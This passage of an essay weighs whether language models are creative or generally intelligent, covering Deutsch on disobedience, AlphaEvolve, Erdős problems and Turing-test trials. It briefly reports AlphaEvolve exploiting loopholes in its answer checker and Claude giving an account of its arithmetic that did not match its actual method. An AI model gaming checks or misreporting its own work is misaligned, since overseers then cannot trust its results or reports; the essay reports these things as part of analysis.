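Deutsch's main reason is that nobody can tell in advance what knowledge a problem will require. If someone in 1900 had asked how to produce as much electricity as people would want in 2000, no one would have said that the answer lay in the properties of uranium. A machine built in 1900 that was incapable of thinking about uranium could never have invented nuclear power. Deutsch thinks any other limit set by the machine's makers would also, sooner or later, leave it with a problem it could not solve.

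Pinker accepted that the machine's knowledge should have no limits, but asked why its goals should have none. Deutsch replied that a creative system has to deal with conflicting goals. It would have to decide whether to pursue steam engines, electrochemistry or solar power, and for this it would need values it could change. With fixed values, it would eventually exhaust what those values allowed.

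Pinker has the stronger argument about electricity. Steam and solar power are means to an end, and a machine could choose freely between them without changing its goal. But Saccheri's case supports Deutsch. Saccheri wanted to vindicate Euclid, and no proof could have done that, because the parallel postulate doesn't follow from the others. He would have had to give up that goal to discover the non-Euclidean geometry in front of him.

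In his essay, Deutsch makes a similar point about chess programs, which he says have improved by restricting their search ever more narrowly to moves likely to lead to a win. An artificial general intelligence could also learn to win, but it might decide mid-game to play the most interesting continuation, or to invent a new game. A chess program can't have such ideas because its designers made it play well by excluding them.

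Disobedience is harder to test for. Deutsch told Naval that he had ordered ChatGPT to disobey him, and that it didn't understand what he was asking. It is hard to say what would have counted as success, since a system that disobeys on request is following an order. Deutsch's essay illustrates the difficulty by imagining disobedience as a compulsory school subject with a test at the end of term, where pupils who stayed away would presumably get extra credit. Brett Hall, who was interviewing Deutsch with Naval, suggested that a future ChatGPT that refused to chat might be an artificial general intelligence, but that its makers would throw it away as a failed program. Deutsch replied, "Because how could you test it?"

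Refusal alone can't be what Deutsch has in mind, because a broken vending machine also fails to do what is asked of it. In the same interview, he described asking a program for a picture of Socrates with his friends. He wanted Socrates no taller than the others, but the program kept drawing him taller. It also drew the young Plato without a shirt, and Deutsch could not get it to add one. When Hall joked that the program was disobedient, Deutsch said "If only." He thought it had failed to understand the request, and said that even the worst human artist would have understood.

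In Hall's more useful version of the idea, every advance in physics requires rejecting some part of existing physics. That kind of disobedience is surely necessary for creating new explanations. But a scientist can overturn a theory while doing what her employer hired her to do. Deutsch could reply that the idea she most needs might be that her employer's project is a mistake, and that a mind unable to consider this would be less creative. That reply shows that a creative system must be able to think its assigned goal is wrong, but not that it must be free to stop working on it.

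### Whether the knowledge was already there

Pinker told Deutsch that he had seen a poem about electrons by ChatGPT on Deutsch's website, and called the program "pretty creative". Deutsch said this was a matter of how we use words, and that even a calculator can produce a number nobody has seen before.

He is right about the calculator. The product of two 20-digit numbers usually has 40 digits, and there are about 10^40 such numbers. If ten billion people had each looked at a different number every second since the Big Bang, they would have seen fewer than 10^28. So a calculator can easily produce a number no one has seen before. But Pinker was praising more than the poem's novelty. The poem also had to make sense, scan and be about electrons, and hardly any random string of words does that. The calculator's number is new but not surprising or valuable, the other two conditions Boden sets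 for a creative product.

Deutsch has a deeper objection, that behaviour can be new without the knowledge behind it being new. Patel asked him whether a cat shows a little creativity when it climbs onto a counter and jumps on a door handle, although it has never seen another cat do so. Deutsch said it doesn't. He gave the example of a wolf chasing a rabbit through a forest, which meets a pattern of trees that no wolf has met before but can avoid them all because of the vast amount of knowledge in its genes. He contrasts this with people around a campfire telling a frightening story about a wolf, which he calls a typical creative activity of the same kind as forming an explanation.

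One of Deutsch's reasons is that the same genetic program would lead the next wolf to do the same thing in the same circumstances. That can't be what separates wolves from thinkers, because he says in his essay that an artificial general intelligence could be deterministic, and then an exact copy of it would also repeat its behavior in the same circumstances. His better reason is that the wolf's genes held the knowledge before the chase began, whereas the storyteller had to make the story up.

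A language model can now tell a frightening story about a wolf. If storytelling is creative no matter who or what does it, the model is creative. Deutsch could answer that the model's knowledge of frightening stories came from the people who wrote its training text, as the wolf's skill came from its genes. By his standard, then, creativity depends on where the knowledge in an output came from, which the type of output can't show.

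This is why he distrusts behavioural tests. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that we cannot tell from a program's utterances who created the knowledge in them unless we have a good explanation of how the program produced them. He discusses robots that learn to walk by artificial evolution. A student may spend months designing the robot and the commands it can follow, and keep adjusting both until the robot walks. The knowledge of how to walk may then have come mostly or entirely from the student.

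In 1976 Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, described AM, a program that began with about a hundred elementary mathematical concepts and some 250 rules of thumb about what to explore and what was interesting. It chose its own directions and arrived at prime numbers and at Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. But in 1984 Lenat and John Seely Brown concluded that AM owed much of its success to Lisp, the programming language it used to represent concepts. Lisp is so close to mathematics that small changes to a Lisp definition often produce something mathematically meaningful, which means that much of the knowledge AM seemed to have created was already in the notation.

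So Deutsch is right that we can't tell from output alone who created the knowledge. But we can investigate where it came from by searching the training text and the published literature, and by asking specialists whether anyone knew the result. Lenat and Brown investigated AM by examining how it worked. Output together with facts of this kind can be very good evidence, and Deutsch seems to accept this when the result is impressive enough.

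### The quantum gravity test

Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI if...* quotes a hypothetical case that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, put to Deutsch in September 2025. In it, a future model, GPT-8, works out a theory of quantum gravity, which would reconcile general relativity with quantum mechanics. GPT-8 can also tell the story of how it did this, including the problems it was thinking about and why it decided to work on that one. Altman added that its answers would still look like a language model's output.

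According to Windows Central, Deutsch agreed that this would be a definitive test. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports only that he would find it convincing evidence. He argues there that we know people are general intelligences "by telling their story", and that human thinking is primarily about choosing motivations, whereas a program that turns prompts into output is given its motivations.

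The theory and the story would both be outputs, so this at first seems inconsistent with what Deutsch says about behavioural tests. His best defence is that nobody has a satisfactory theory of quantum gravity, so if GPT-8 produced one, no programmer could have put it in and no training text could have contained it. Everyone would have a good explanation of where the knowledge came from, which is what he had asked for. Similarly, because recognising success is easier than specifying it, his essay can consistently say that we'll know an artificial general intelligence when we see one while denying that anyone could write a test in advance and train a program to pass it.

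The story is a less reliable part of the test. Claude's account of how it had added 36 and 59 did not match the method Anthropic's researchers found inside it. Language models are also trained on many scientists' accounts of their own discoveries, so they could write a moving one about quantum gravity whether or not it was true. The story would be good evidence only if researchers could compare it with records of the work, such as the model's failed attempts and their order.

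Deutsch has also proposed a test that involves no story. He told Naval that if chatbots prove the Riemann conjecture, a statement about how the prime numbers are distributed, "then I'm wrong". He didn't expect them to prove it or anything like it, though he thought they might do amazing things while trying. Riemann posed the problem in 1859, so a model that solved it would not have invented its own question, and mathematicians could check the proof without knowing why the model worked on it. If such a proof would pass his test, choosing one's own problems is less essential to his view than he usually says.

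Windows Central raises a different objection, that a system could solve quantum gravity without being good at much else. This is a fair point if general intelligence means breadth. It is weaker against Deutsch, who believes that anything that can create explanations at all can in principle create any explanation.

Both tests depend on our being sure that nobody already had the answer. We could be nearly certain of that for quantum gravity, and fairly confident for thousands of lesser problems. If solving quantum gravity would be convincing evidence, solving one of these ought to be some evidence. Deutsch could say that lesser problems can be solved by exploring within an existing framework, while quantum gravity would need a new one. He may be right, but that is a claim about how hard the problems are, and people have misjudged that before.

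### Results that people could check

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, comes closer to conjecture and criticism than a chatbot does. People supply a problem, a starting program and a way of scoring solutions. A language model proposes changes to the program, and a separate evaluator runs the new version and scores it. AlphaEvolve keeps a collection of the better programs and includes some of them, with their scores, in the model's next prompt.

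Its best-known result is about multiplying matrices, which are square grids of numbers. The method taught in schools multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices with 64 multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method for 2 × 2 matrices that takes 7 multiplications where the school method takes 8, and applying it twice handles the 4 × 4 case in 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 and works for complex numbers. The difference adds up, because one can treat a large matrix as a 4 × 4 grid of smaller ones and use the method again on each. For a matrix with about a million rows, ten rounds of this reduce the number of multiplications by a further 19%:

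1 − (48/49)^10 ≈ 0.19

DeepMind's researchers chose the problem, and anyone can check the answer by working through the algebra. Some related results already existed. A 1970 method by Abraham Waksman needs only 46 multiplications, but it relies on a × b being equal to b × a, which holds for numbers but not for matrices, so the method can't be used again on the smaller grids. DeepMind's earlier program AlphaTensor had found a method that needs 47, but it works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0.

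In Boden's terms, this looks like exploration. People had laid out a space of possible methods, and AlphaEvolve found one that they had missed for 56 years. When DeepMind tried it on more than 50 open problems in mathematics, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in about three-quarters and improved on it in about a fifth.

Deutsch told Naval that a creative thinker whose conjecture fails knows how to use the failure to make a better one, and that existing systems lack this ability. AlphaEvolve has a limited form of it, since the scores of earlier attempts affect later ones. But a score is only a measure of how bad a program is, not an explanation of why, and the people who set the problem fix the standard of criticism in advance. The mathematician Terence Tao and three colleagues used AlphaEvolve on 67 problems later in 2025 and found that it sometimes exploited loopholes in the program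 that checked its answers. A person who understood the problem would have known that Tao and his colleagues didn't want this.

Proofs come closer to what Deutsch is asking for, because a good proof often explains why a statement is true. He told Naval that we create knowledge in mathematics the same way we do in physics or psychology. The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom lists on a website. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten of the unsolved ones. Bloom called this a dramatic misrepresentation. His site lists a problem as open if he doesn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found solutions that other people had already published. Finding them was useful, but the knowledge in them was clearly given knowledge in Deutsch's sense.

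Problem 728 on Bloom's list, which asks when one product of factorials divides another, turned out differently. In January 2026 people used GPT-5.2 and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, to produce a proof, which the proof checker Lean verified. Tao judged that AI had solved the problem more or less autonomously, after some feedback on a first attempt. As far as he and others could tell, the result was not in the literature, although they found similar results with similar proofs. Erdős's wording was unclear, so visitors to Bloom's site also had to reconstruct what he meant.

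In a case from biology, the output was an explanation. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London spent years working out how certain pieces of DNA found in bacteria spread to so many species. They concluded that the DNA takes tails from different viruses, and each kind of tail lets it enter different bacteria. Before they published this, they put the question to AI co-scientist, a system that Google built from its Gemini language models. Within two days it produced a list of hypotheses with theirs at the top. Penadés was so surprised that he asked Google whether it had access to his computer.

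It didn't, but the system did have a 2023 paper in which his team had reported an important part of the answer. Penadés said afterwards that all the pieces had been published and that the system had put them together. That is combinational creativity almost by definition. The hypothesis is also a conjecture that explains something, so it counts against the idea that language models can't produce explanations at all. The criticism came from people, who had already done the experiments and knew the hypothesis was right.

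| Result | Who chose the problem | Who or what checked it | What people had already published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication (AlphaEvolve) | DeepMind's researchers | Exact calculation | Methods with 49 multiplications, or fewer under special conditions |
| Ten Erdős problems (GPT-5) | Erdős | The authors and readers of the original papers | The solutions themselves |
| Erdős problem 728 (GPT-5.2 and Aristotle) | Erdős, with help from Bloom's visitors on the wording | Lean | Similar results with similar proofs |
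| How bacterial DNA spreads (AI co-scientist) | Penadés and his colleagues | Their earlier experiments | The pieces of the explanation |

Two of these results, the matrix method and the proof of problem 728, seem to have been new to everyone. By Boden's standards they count as creative if they are also valuable and surprising. Deutsch could accept that they are new but point out that every entry in the second column of the table is a person or a group of people.

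It isn't clear how much this matters for a single result. In 1939 George Dantzig, a student at Berkeley, arrived late for a lecture and copied two problems from the blackboard, thinking they were homework. They were unsolved problems in statistics, and his solutions became part of his doctoral thesis. Dantzig hadn't chosen the problems or known they were unsolved, but nobody would call his proofs uncreative for that reason. Deutsch could reply that Dantzig was free to ignore his homework. That is true of Dantzig, but we couldn't have learned it by reading his proofs.

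### Interpolation and goals

Some sceptics expect results like these to stay close to what people already know. The 2026 essay *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated*, for instance, relies on the claim that networks interpolate well but extrapolate poorly. Strictly, a new point interpolates a set of examples if it lies between them, meaning inside the smallest convex shape that contains them all.

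In this sense, networks hardly ever interpolate. Randall Balestriero, Jerome Pesenti and Yann LeCun pointed this out in 2021, using an older theorem about points scattered at random in a ball with d dimensions. When d is large, a new point will probably lie between the existing ones only if their number exceeds roughly

2^(d/2) / d

For 200 dimensions that is about 6 × 10^27 examples, and language models represent each token with thousands of numbers. Nearly everything they handle successfully is therefore extrapolation by this definition. LeCun is a prominent critic of language models, so he had no wish to make them look good. The essay's author could reply that they meant extrapolation more loosely, as solving problems of an unfamiliar kind. That claim is sensible, but no geometrical fact about networks supports it, and people would have to test it separately on each kind of problem.

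A better argument for the sceptic concerns goals. In their 2015 book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman argue that the steps leading to a great discovery rarely resemble it, so anyone who measures progress by closeness to the goal will overlook them. They had tested this earlier with simulated robots in mazes. An evolutionary algorithm that favoured robots finishing closer to the exit got stuck in dead ends near it, and solved the harder of two mazes in only 3 of 40 runs. It solved that maze in 39 of 40 runs when it instead favoured robots that ended up somewhere new, however far from the exit.

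This supports Deutsch's view that a fixed objective can hinder discovery. But the successful method was also a simple program, so searching without a fixed objective doesn't require anything mysterious. It worked because the maze was small and had a limited number of new places to reach. In mathematics or biology, the possible new results are endless and most are worthless. A program that searched only for novelty would keep producing worthless ones, such as the products of new pairs of 20-digit numbers.

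A program that looks for new things would need some sense of which ones are interesting. Lenat tried to write that sense down as rules for AM. In 2023 Jenny Zhang and colleagues, including Lehman and Stanley, instead used a language model to pick out interesting tasks for a learning program to try next, and the program learned more than when it picked tasks at random. The model's sense of what is interesting came from human text, so Deutsch could again say that people had supplied the knowledge. Scientists also get their taste from other people at first, although the best of them often come to disagree with their teachers about which problems matter.

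## Whether talking well is evidence of general intelligence

Most people who think language models are intelligent have never asked one to prove a theorem, but they have talked to one. They reason in the opposite direction from the argument from construction, starting with what the system does and not with how engineers made it:

1. Only a generally intelligent system could converse sensibly on any subject.
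2. Some language models converse sensibly on any subject.
3. So some language models are generally intelligent.

People who argue this way usually use "general intelligence" to mean broad competence. Both premises are disputable, and the first is much older than computers.

### Why conversation became the test

In *Discourse on the method* (1637), the philosopher René Descartes imagined machines that looked like people and copied their actions, and he gave two ways to tell them apart from us. The first was that he thought a machine could never vary its words to reply sensibly to whatever anyone said, which even the dullest people can do. He accepted that it could utter words in response to what someone did to it, such as asking what you wanted if you touched it in one place, or crying out in pain if you touched it in another. The second was that a machine would fail at some things, though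 it might do others better than we do.

Descartes supported both claims with the same argument. He held that reason is a "universal instrument" that works on every occasion, whereas a machine's parts "need a particular arrangement for each particular action". People can say indefinitely many things, so no machine could contain enough arrangements.

Descartes' argument is itself an argument from construction. It was a good argument about clockwork, but it fails for computers because one fixed arrangement of parts can run any program. Descartes was still right that nobody could build a machine with a separate part for each reply, and nobody could build Block's look-up machine for the same reason. Anything that converses well must use a more compact method, though that method isn't necessarily reason.

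In Turing's imitation game, an interrogator questions a man and a woman in writing to find out which is the woman. A computer then takes the man's part. Rapaport (2026) points out in *Has AI Succeeded?* that Turing offered the game to replace the question of whether machines can think, and that he hardly used the word "intelligence" outside the title of his paper.

Turing chose conversation because it can include almost any other test. According to Physics World's *The Turing Test 2.0*, he considered mathematics, chess and art, and found that conversation could cover them all. In his sample questions, the interrogator asks for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move. The witness takes about 30 seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764 and answers 105,621, which is too low by 100. People make mistakes like that, so never making them would reveal that the witness was a machine.

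He also described a version without the second player, which examiners already used under the name *viva voce* to find out whether a student understood something or had learnt it "parrot fashion". In his example, a witness has written a sonnet that begins by comparing someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether a spring day would do as well, and the witness says it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests a winter's day, which would scan, but the witness replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. A student who had memorised the sonnet could hardly have memorised an answer to every question about it as well.

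Conversation is worth taking seriously as evidence of general intelligence because it can reach any subject and nobody can prepare for all of it. But both reasons depend on what the questioner asks. For example, most conversations don't include a chess problem, even though they could.

### Five minutes with GPT-4.5

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran the three-party game with 126 undergraduates and 158 workers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each interrogator messaged a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then chose the one they thought was human. If interrogators could not tell the machine from the person, they would choose the machine half the time.

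Two of the machines were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1. Jones and Bergen told each of them to convince the interrogator that it was human. In some games they also gave it the persona of a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who used slang, mostly wrote fewer than five words at a time and didn't claim to know much about the world. For comparison, they included GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, without the persona, and ELIZA, a 1960s program that follows simple rules, such as turning "I am unhappy" into a question about how long the person has been unhappy.

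| Machine | Undergraduates chose it as human | Prolific workers chose it as human | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 with the persona over a real person as the human nearly three times out of four. They weren't just guessing, since they usually recognized ELIZA, a weak program, as the machine.

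Earlier trials used an easier design, in which the interrogator talked to one witness and decided whether it was a person. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023), interrogators took GPT-4 with its best prompt for a human in 49.7% of games, compared with 66% for people. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reported 54% for GPT-4 and 67% for people. ELIZA scored 22% in both trials.

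Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes, which in the three-party game means the machine must win at least 30% of the time. GPT-4.5 did that overall even without the persona, but ELIZA came close with the Prolific workers, so Turing's figure can't be a pass mark for intelligence.

The scores also don't follow ability very closely. GPT-4o could write working programs and translate between dozens of languages, but it did no better than ELIZA. The persona doubled GPT-4.5's score without changing its weights, partly by telling it to hide what it knew. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because they thought an AI wouldn't be so rude. Interrogators were more likely than usual to be right when they picked a witness as the human for not knowing something.

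Jones and Bergen accept that the game tests how humanlike a machine seems, not directly how intelligent it is. The median game had eight messages. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%.

But they deny that GPT-4.5 won on style alone, because it had to seem more human than the real person in the same game. This isn't quite convincing. If interrogators expect an AI to be polite and well informed, a model playing a terse and ignorant character could beat a polite and well-informed person on style. Their better argument is that a model is very flexible if it can take on a character from a short description and stay in character whatever comes up. ELIZA can't do anything like it. The trial is good evidence of that flexibility, but five minutes of small talk can't show how far it extends.

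### The claim that general intelligence is already here

In October 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in the magazine *Noema* that the language models of the time already had the most important parts of artificial general intelligence. Older AI systems each did one job, but these models could discuss almost any topic, perform tasks their makers hadn't planned for, and learn a new task from instructions or a few examples in the prompt. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compared them to ENIAC, an electronic computer from 1945 that was slow and unreliable by later standards but is still considered a general-purpose computer.

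The comparison with ENIAC helps to separate generality from quality. Its weakness is that general intelligence has no precise definition, whereas a general-purpose computer does, and ENIAC met that definition apart from its limited memory. A sceptic can therefore say that the models of 2023 were wide-ranging without being intelligent.

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a 2026 comment in *Nature* by Chen, Belkin and colleagues, defines general intelligence as enough breadth and depth of cognitive ability, judged by comparison with clear cases such as people. Breadth covers areas such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth means performing strongly in them. According to Erika Johnson, who wrote about the comment for the University of California, the definition doesn't require a system to be perfect, master everything, work like a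 human brain or surpass people, since no individual person could meet all those conditions.

They then assess three levels of evidence. The lowest is holding an adequate conversation, which they connect with Turing's test. The second includes winning gold medals in olympiads (international competitions for school students) and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people achieve. They conclude that the leading models have reached the first two levels, and that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence. Critics who treat their case as a defence of the Turing test therefore overlook most of it.

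Their replies to objections vary in quality. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on a philosophy news site, drew comments that quote several of these replies and criticise them:

- **Language models don't set their own goals.** Chen and colleagues compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that gives accurate answers only when someone asks. Will Conner replies in the comments that a general intelligence may have to form new goals when it meets new situations. The Oracle is a good answer if general intelligence means competence, but it would not satisfy Deutsch.
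- **They have no bodies.** We would call an alien intelligent if it spoke to us only by radio, and Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. The alien is the better example, because Hawking had a body and had learned about the world with it.
- **They state falsehoods confidently.** People also have false memories. One commenter answers that a professor can usually say where her knowledge gives out, while a model's errors are unpredictable. This goes too far, since researchers at Anthropic reported in 2022 that large models could often estimate whether their answers were right.
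- **They need far more examples than a child.** Chen and colleagues reply that someone who took ten years to master chess plays just as well as someone who took one. That is true of skill at chess. But part of what we admire in an intelligent person is how quickly she copes with something unfamiliar, so slow learning does seem to count against general intelligence.
- **They have no model of the world.** Chen and colleagues say this requires only the ability to predict what would happen if things were different. The network that predicted orbits but not forces shows how easily a system can do well on one set of predictions and badly on another.

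Daniel Story, another commenter, points out that Chen and colleagues start from a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They later dismiss tasks that involve movement as an anthropocentric requirement, he argues, although their definition was already anthropocentric. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, makes the related complaint that they slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". The second term often also implies a machine that could do most people's jobs, and good conversation is much weaker evidence for that.

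### ELIZA, the octopus and the brain

People have long been too quick to see minds in machines that talk. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, recalled that his secretary had watched him work on the program for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. If people respond this way to a program that rearranges their own sentences, their impression that a language model is intelligent may be weak evidence that it is.

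This is a good reason to distrust impressions, but it can't explain the whole difference between ELIZA and a language model. When Jones and Bergen's interrogators had to choose between ELIZA and a person, they chose the person 77% of the time. ELIZA also can't summarise a contract or find the mistake in a proof, and whether a system can do these things doesn't depend on anyone's impression of it.

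Emily Bender and Alexander Koller described a subtler problem in a 2020 thought experiment. Two people on separate desert islands send each other messages through an underwater cable, which an octopus taps. The octopus has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding patterns and eventually learns to predict how one of the islanders will reply. It then cuts the cable and replies in that islander's place.

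The octopus can reply convincingly as long as the talk is trivial. When the other islander describes a coconut catapult she has invented, it can answer with the sort of praise that followed similar messages. Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to defend herself with only some sticks. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus can't help, because it has no idea what "bear" or "stick" refers to. They conclude that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning.

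The octopus argument has turned out to be wrong as a prediction of what language models would be able to say. Bender and Koller gave the bear message to GPT-2, which replied with nonsense, but current models give sensible advice about bears. One reason is that the octopus overheard only two people's everyday messages, whereas a language model has read many descriptions of bears, sticks and how people have survived attacks. The Othello network also shows that a system can learn something about a board from only lists of moves. And Bender and Koller limited their argument to systems trained on form alone, so it doesn't apply to the many current models that are trained on pictures as well as text.

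A defender of the argument may be right that good advice about bears still isn't understanding, because nothing connects the model's words to real bears. But the argument then reaches the same conclusion as Searle's Chinese room and no longer predicts that the model will fail at anything. Bender and Koller also describe their octopus as "hyper-intelligent", and it fails because it has never had the chance to learn about bears. So even if the thought experiment shows that a system can lack meaning, it doesn't show that the system lacks intelligence.

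Neuroscience provides another reason to separate talk from thought. Some people lose nearly all their language after a stroke but can still do arithmetic, play chess and work out what someone else believes. In brain scans of healthy people, the areas that respond strongly to sentences respond very little to sums or logic puzzles. Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and colleagues used these findings in *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*, first released in 2023. They distinguish formal linguistic competence, which is knowing the rules and patterns of a language, from functional competence, which is using language to do things in the world and draws on reasoning, knowledge and social understanding. They found that language models had become very good at formal competence but remained patchy at functional competence. They warned against assuming that anything good at language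 must be good at thought.

The stroke patients show that people can think without language. They don't show the converse, that something can use language well without thinking, which the warning depends on. For grammar, the converse is obviously true of machines, since a Markov chain can write nearly grammatical nonsense. But Turing's examiner tests for more than grammar. A witness who explains why a winter's day would be the wrong comparison shows functional competence, which by Mahowald and colleagues' own account draws on more than language. Their distinction is therefore a good reason to judge a model by whether what it writes is right, rather than by how smoothly it writes.

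### Replies that appeal to how the models work

Several critics of the *Nature* comment argue that we should judge language models differently from people because of where the models' words come from. In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Tech Policy Press, 2026), Salvaggio objects that engineers design these systems to produce the signs by which we recognise thought. He calls it circular to use the same tests to build a system and to evaluate it. When a model passes a law exam, he would say only that it behaves as if it knew the law.

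Salvaggio's objection is serious when the test is whether people are impressed, because human raters helped to train the model. It is weaker when passing requires getting something right. A driving school also prepares its pupils for a particular test, but the test is still informative because they can't pass without controlling a car. Salvaggio himself says that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that codes, since the program either runs or doesn't. He thinks many uses of language are different. For instance, a model can produce consoling words without providing anyone's presence. But being present isn't a matter of intelligence, since a brilliant person may still fail to comfort anyone.

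In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that the same behaviour can come from very different processes. In 1964 psychologists trained pigeons to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without. The pigeons could then sort pictures they had never seen, but nobody concluded that they could reason about people. The paper also describes an experiment in which language models often agreed with people about which news sources were reliable. When there was little evidence, though, the people tended to withhold judgment, while the models gave confident verdicts.

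They infer that similar behaviour is no evidence of whether the processes underneath support general intelligence. Their own example suggests otherwise, because the researchers discovered the difference from behaviour, by looking at how confident the answers were as well as the answers themselves. A single task can be misleading, but each further task rules out some of the processes that could have produced the earlier results.

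Vannacci's letter to *Nature*, *AI and the human mind* (2026), applies the argument from construction directly. Chen and colleagues treat people and language models as two black boxes and compare their outputs, but Vannacci thinks only people are black boxes. He argues that we attribute intelligence to each other because we have no other explanation of what we do. In his view, the statistical optimisation of token prediction already explains what language models do, so we don't need to suppose that they are intelligent as well. He would accept artificial general intelligence only if a system's behaviour could not be "fully accounted for" by its known mechanism.

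Vannacci's "known mechanism" leaves out the algorithm the model learned, which researchers only partly understand. His standard would also count against people if neuroscientists ever explained the brain completely. But he is right that two systems can give the same answers and still deserve different verdicts because of what we know about them.

Rapaport thinks that what these systems are matters less than how we regard them. He says there are many Turing-like tests rather than one, and borrows Dennett's distinction between friendly conversation and aggressive probing. Someone who accepts the AI-written summary above her search results is a friendly judge, whether or not she realises it, because she treats the program's answer as she would a knowledgeable person's. An expert who looks for weaknesses may reach the opposite verdict on the same system.

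This is a good description of how people behave, and many of the social consequences depend on that behavior. But the friendly judge and the expert can't both be right about whether to rely on the system for something important, and to settle that they have to find out what it can do.

### Two ways to read the same success

Deutsch once thought that a program would need general intelligence to hold an open-ended conversation. After language models began to do so, he dropped this view but still denied that they were generally intelligent. In Sana's *The beginning of infinity*, a podcast interview, he says that Turing used the imitation game as part of an argument against people who thought machine intelligence was impossible, and never meant it as a test of general intelligence. Deutsch thinks Turing would have accepted that a program could pass without general intelligence or fail despite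 having it.

Deutsch's change of mind is logically consistent. If only a generally intelligent system could converse on any subject, and language models can, then they are generally intelligent. Anyone who is sure they are not has to give up one of the premises, and Deutsch gave up the first. Someone more confident of that premise will accept the conclusion instead. The models' success doesn't settle who is right, because each side rejects the other's starting point.

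The same question came up earlier with chess. In 1979 Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would also be generally intelligent. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, people concluded that chess required less intelligence than they had thought, and hardly anyone concluded that Deep Blue was generally intelligent. They were clearly right, since Deep Blue could do nothing but play chess.

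The chess case suggests a way to choose between the two readings without merely restating a prior opinion. A generally intelligent system should be good at many things besides those used to judge it intelligent. Deep Blue fails this test because it could only play chess. Language models do much better, since the systems that chat also write programs, translate and solve mathematical problems. However, the bag of heuristics for arithmetic shows that a model can succeed at a task with a less general method than one would expect.

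A sceptic risks dropping every test as soon as a machine passes it. He can avoid this by saying in advance what would change his mind, as Deutsch did by accepting Altman's quantum gravity test.

Gustav Söderström, an executive at Spotify who took part in the podcast, argued that engineers roughly copied the neurons of the brain and got output that looks like ours, so the simplest explanation is that the models do what we do. Deutsch replied that they don't do what we do, even in their output. He allowed that people also do things that create no knowledge, such as adding 357 and 753, which he called mindless. Another weakness of Söderström's argument is that the models learned from text that people wrote, which also explains why their output looks like ours.

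### How much fluent talk should count

The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes this point with an analogy in a comment on Daily Nous. In a grocery shop, you can tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree. But if you knew that many people had spent a long time making imitation fruit, and that some of it might be on the shelf, a glance would no longer be enough. Maudlin concludes that it isn't prejudice to trust intelligent-seeming words more when they come from a person.

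Bayes' rule shows how this works. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after = odds before × P(talk | general intelligence) / P(talk | no general intelligence)

The fraction on the right measures how strong the evidence is. Suppose, for illustration, that before hearing a machine speak you give it a 10% chance of being generally intelligent, or odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that a generally intelligent machine would have a 90% chance of talking well.

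Now suppose the machine has had access to no human writing except a dictionary and a grammar, which is roughly the situation Descartes and Turing had in mind. Without general intelligence, it would have very little chance of talking sensibly about whatever subject you raised, say 1 in 1,000. The fraction is 0.9/0.001 = 900, which turns odds of 1 to 9 into 100 to 1, or a 99% probability that the machine has general intelligence.

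If engineers have instead trained the machine on trillions of words of human conversation, argument and explanation, it has a much better chance of talking well without general intelligence. If that chance is 50%, the fraction falls to 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and the probability rises only from 10% to about 17%, even if the conversation is word for word the same in both cases.

So knowing how a system was made can make evidence much weaker, but it can't turn that evidence into a disproof. If training on human text made good talk equally likely with and without general intelligence, the fraction would be 1, and you would be left with the 10% you started with. Vannacci's alternative explanation could at most have this effect. To bring the probability down to zero, he would need a reason to think that such a system couldn't be generally intelligent, which is what the argument from construction was supposed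 to provide.

People disagree most about the 50% figure, the chance that an unintelligent system would talk well. It would be circular to argue that this chance must be high because language models talk well and aren't intelligent. In the same discussion, Maudlin says language models prove that an unintelligent system with generally good output needn't be larger than the visible universe, as Block's machine would have to be, but they prove this only if they are unintelligent. One better reason to think the chance is fairly high is that BERT passed tests by noticing words like "not". But nobody has a good way to measure the chance, and somebody who put it at 5% would reach a probability of 67% from the same conversation.

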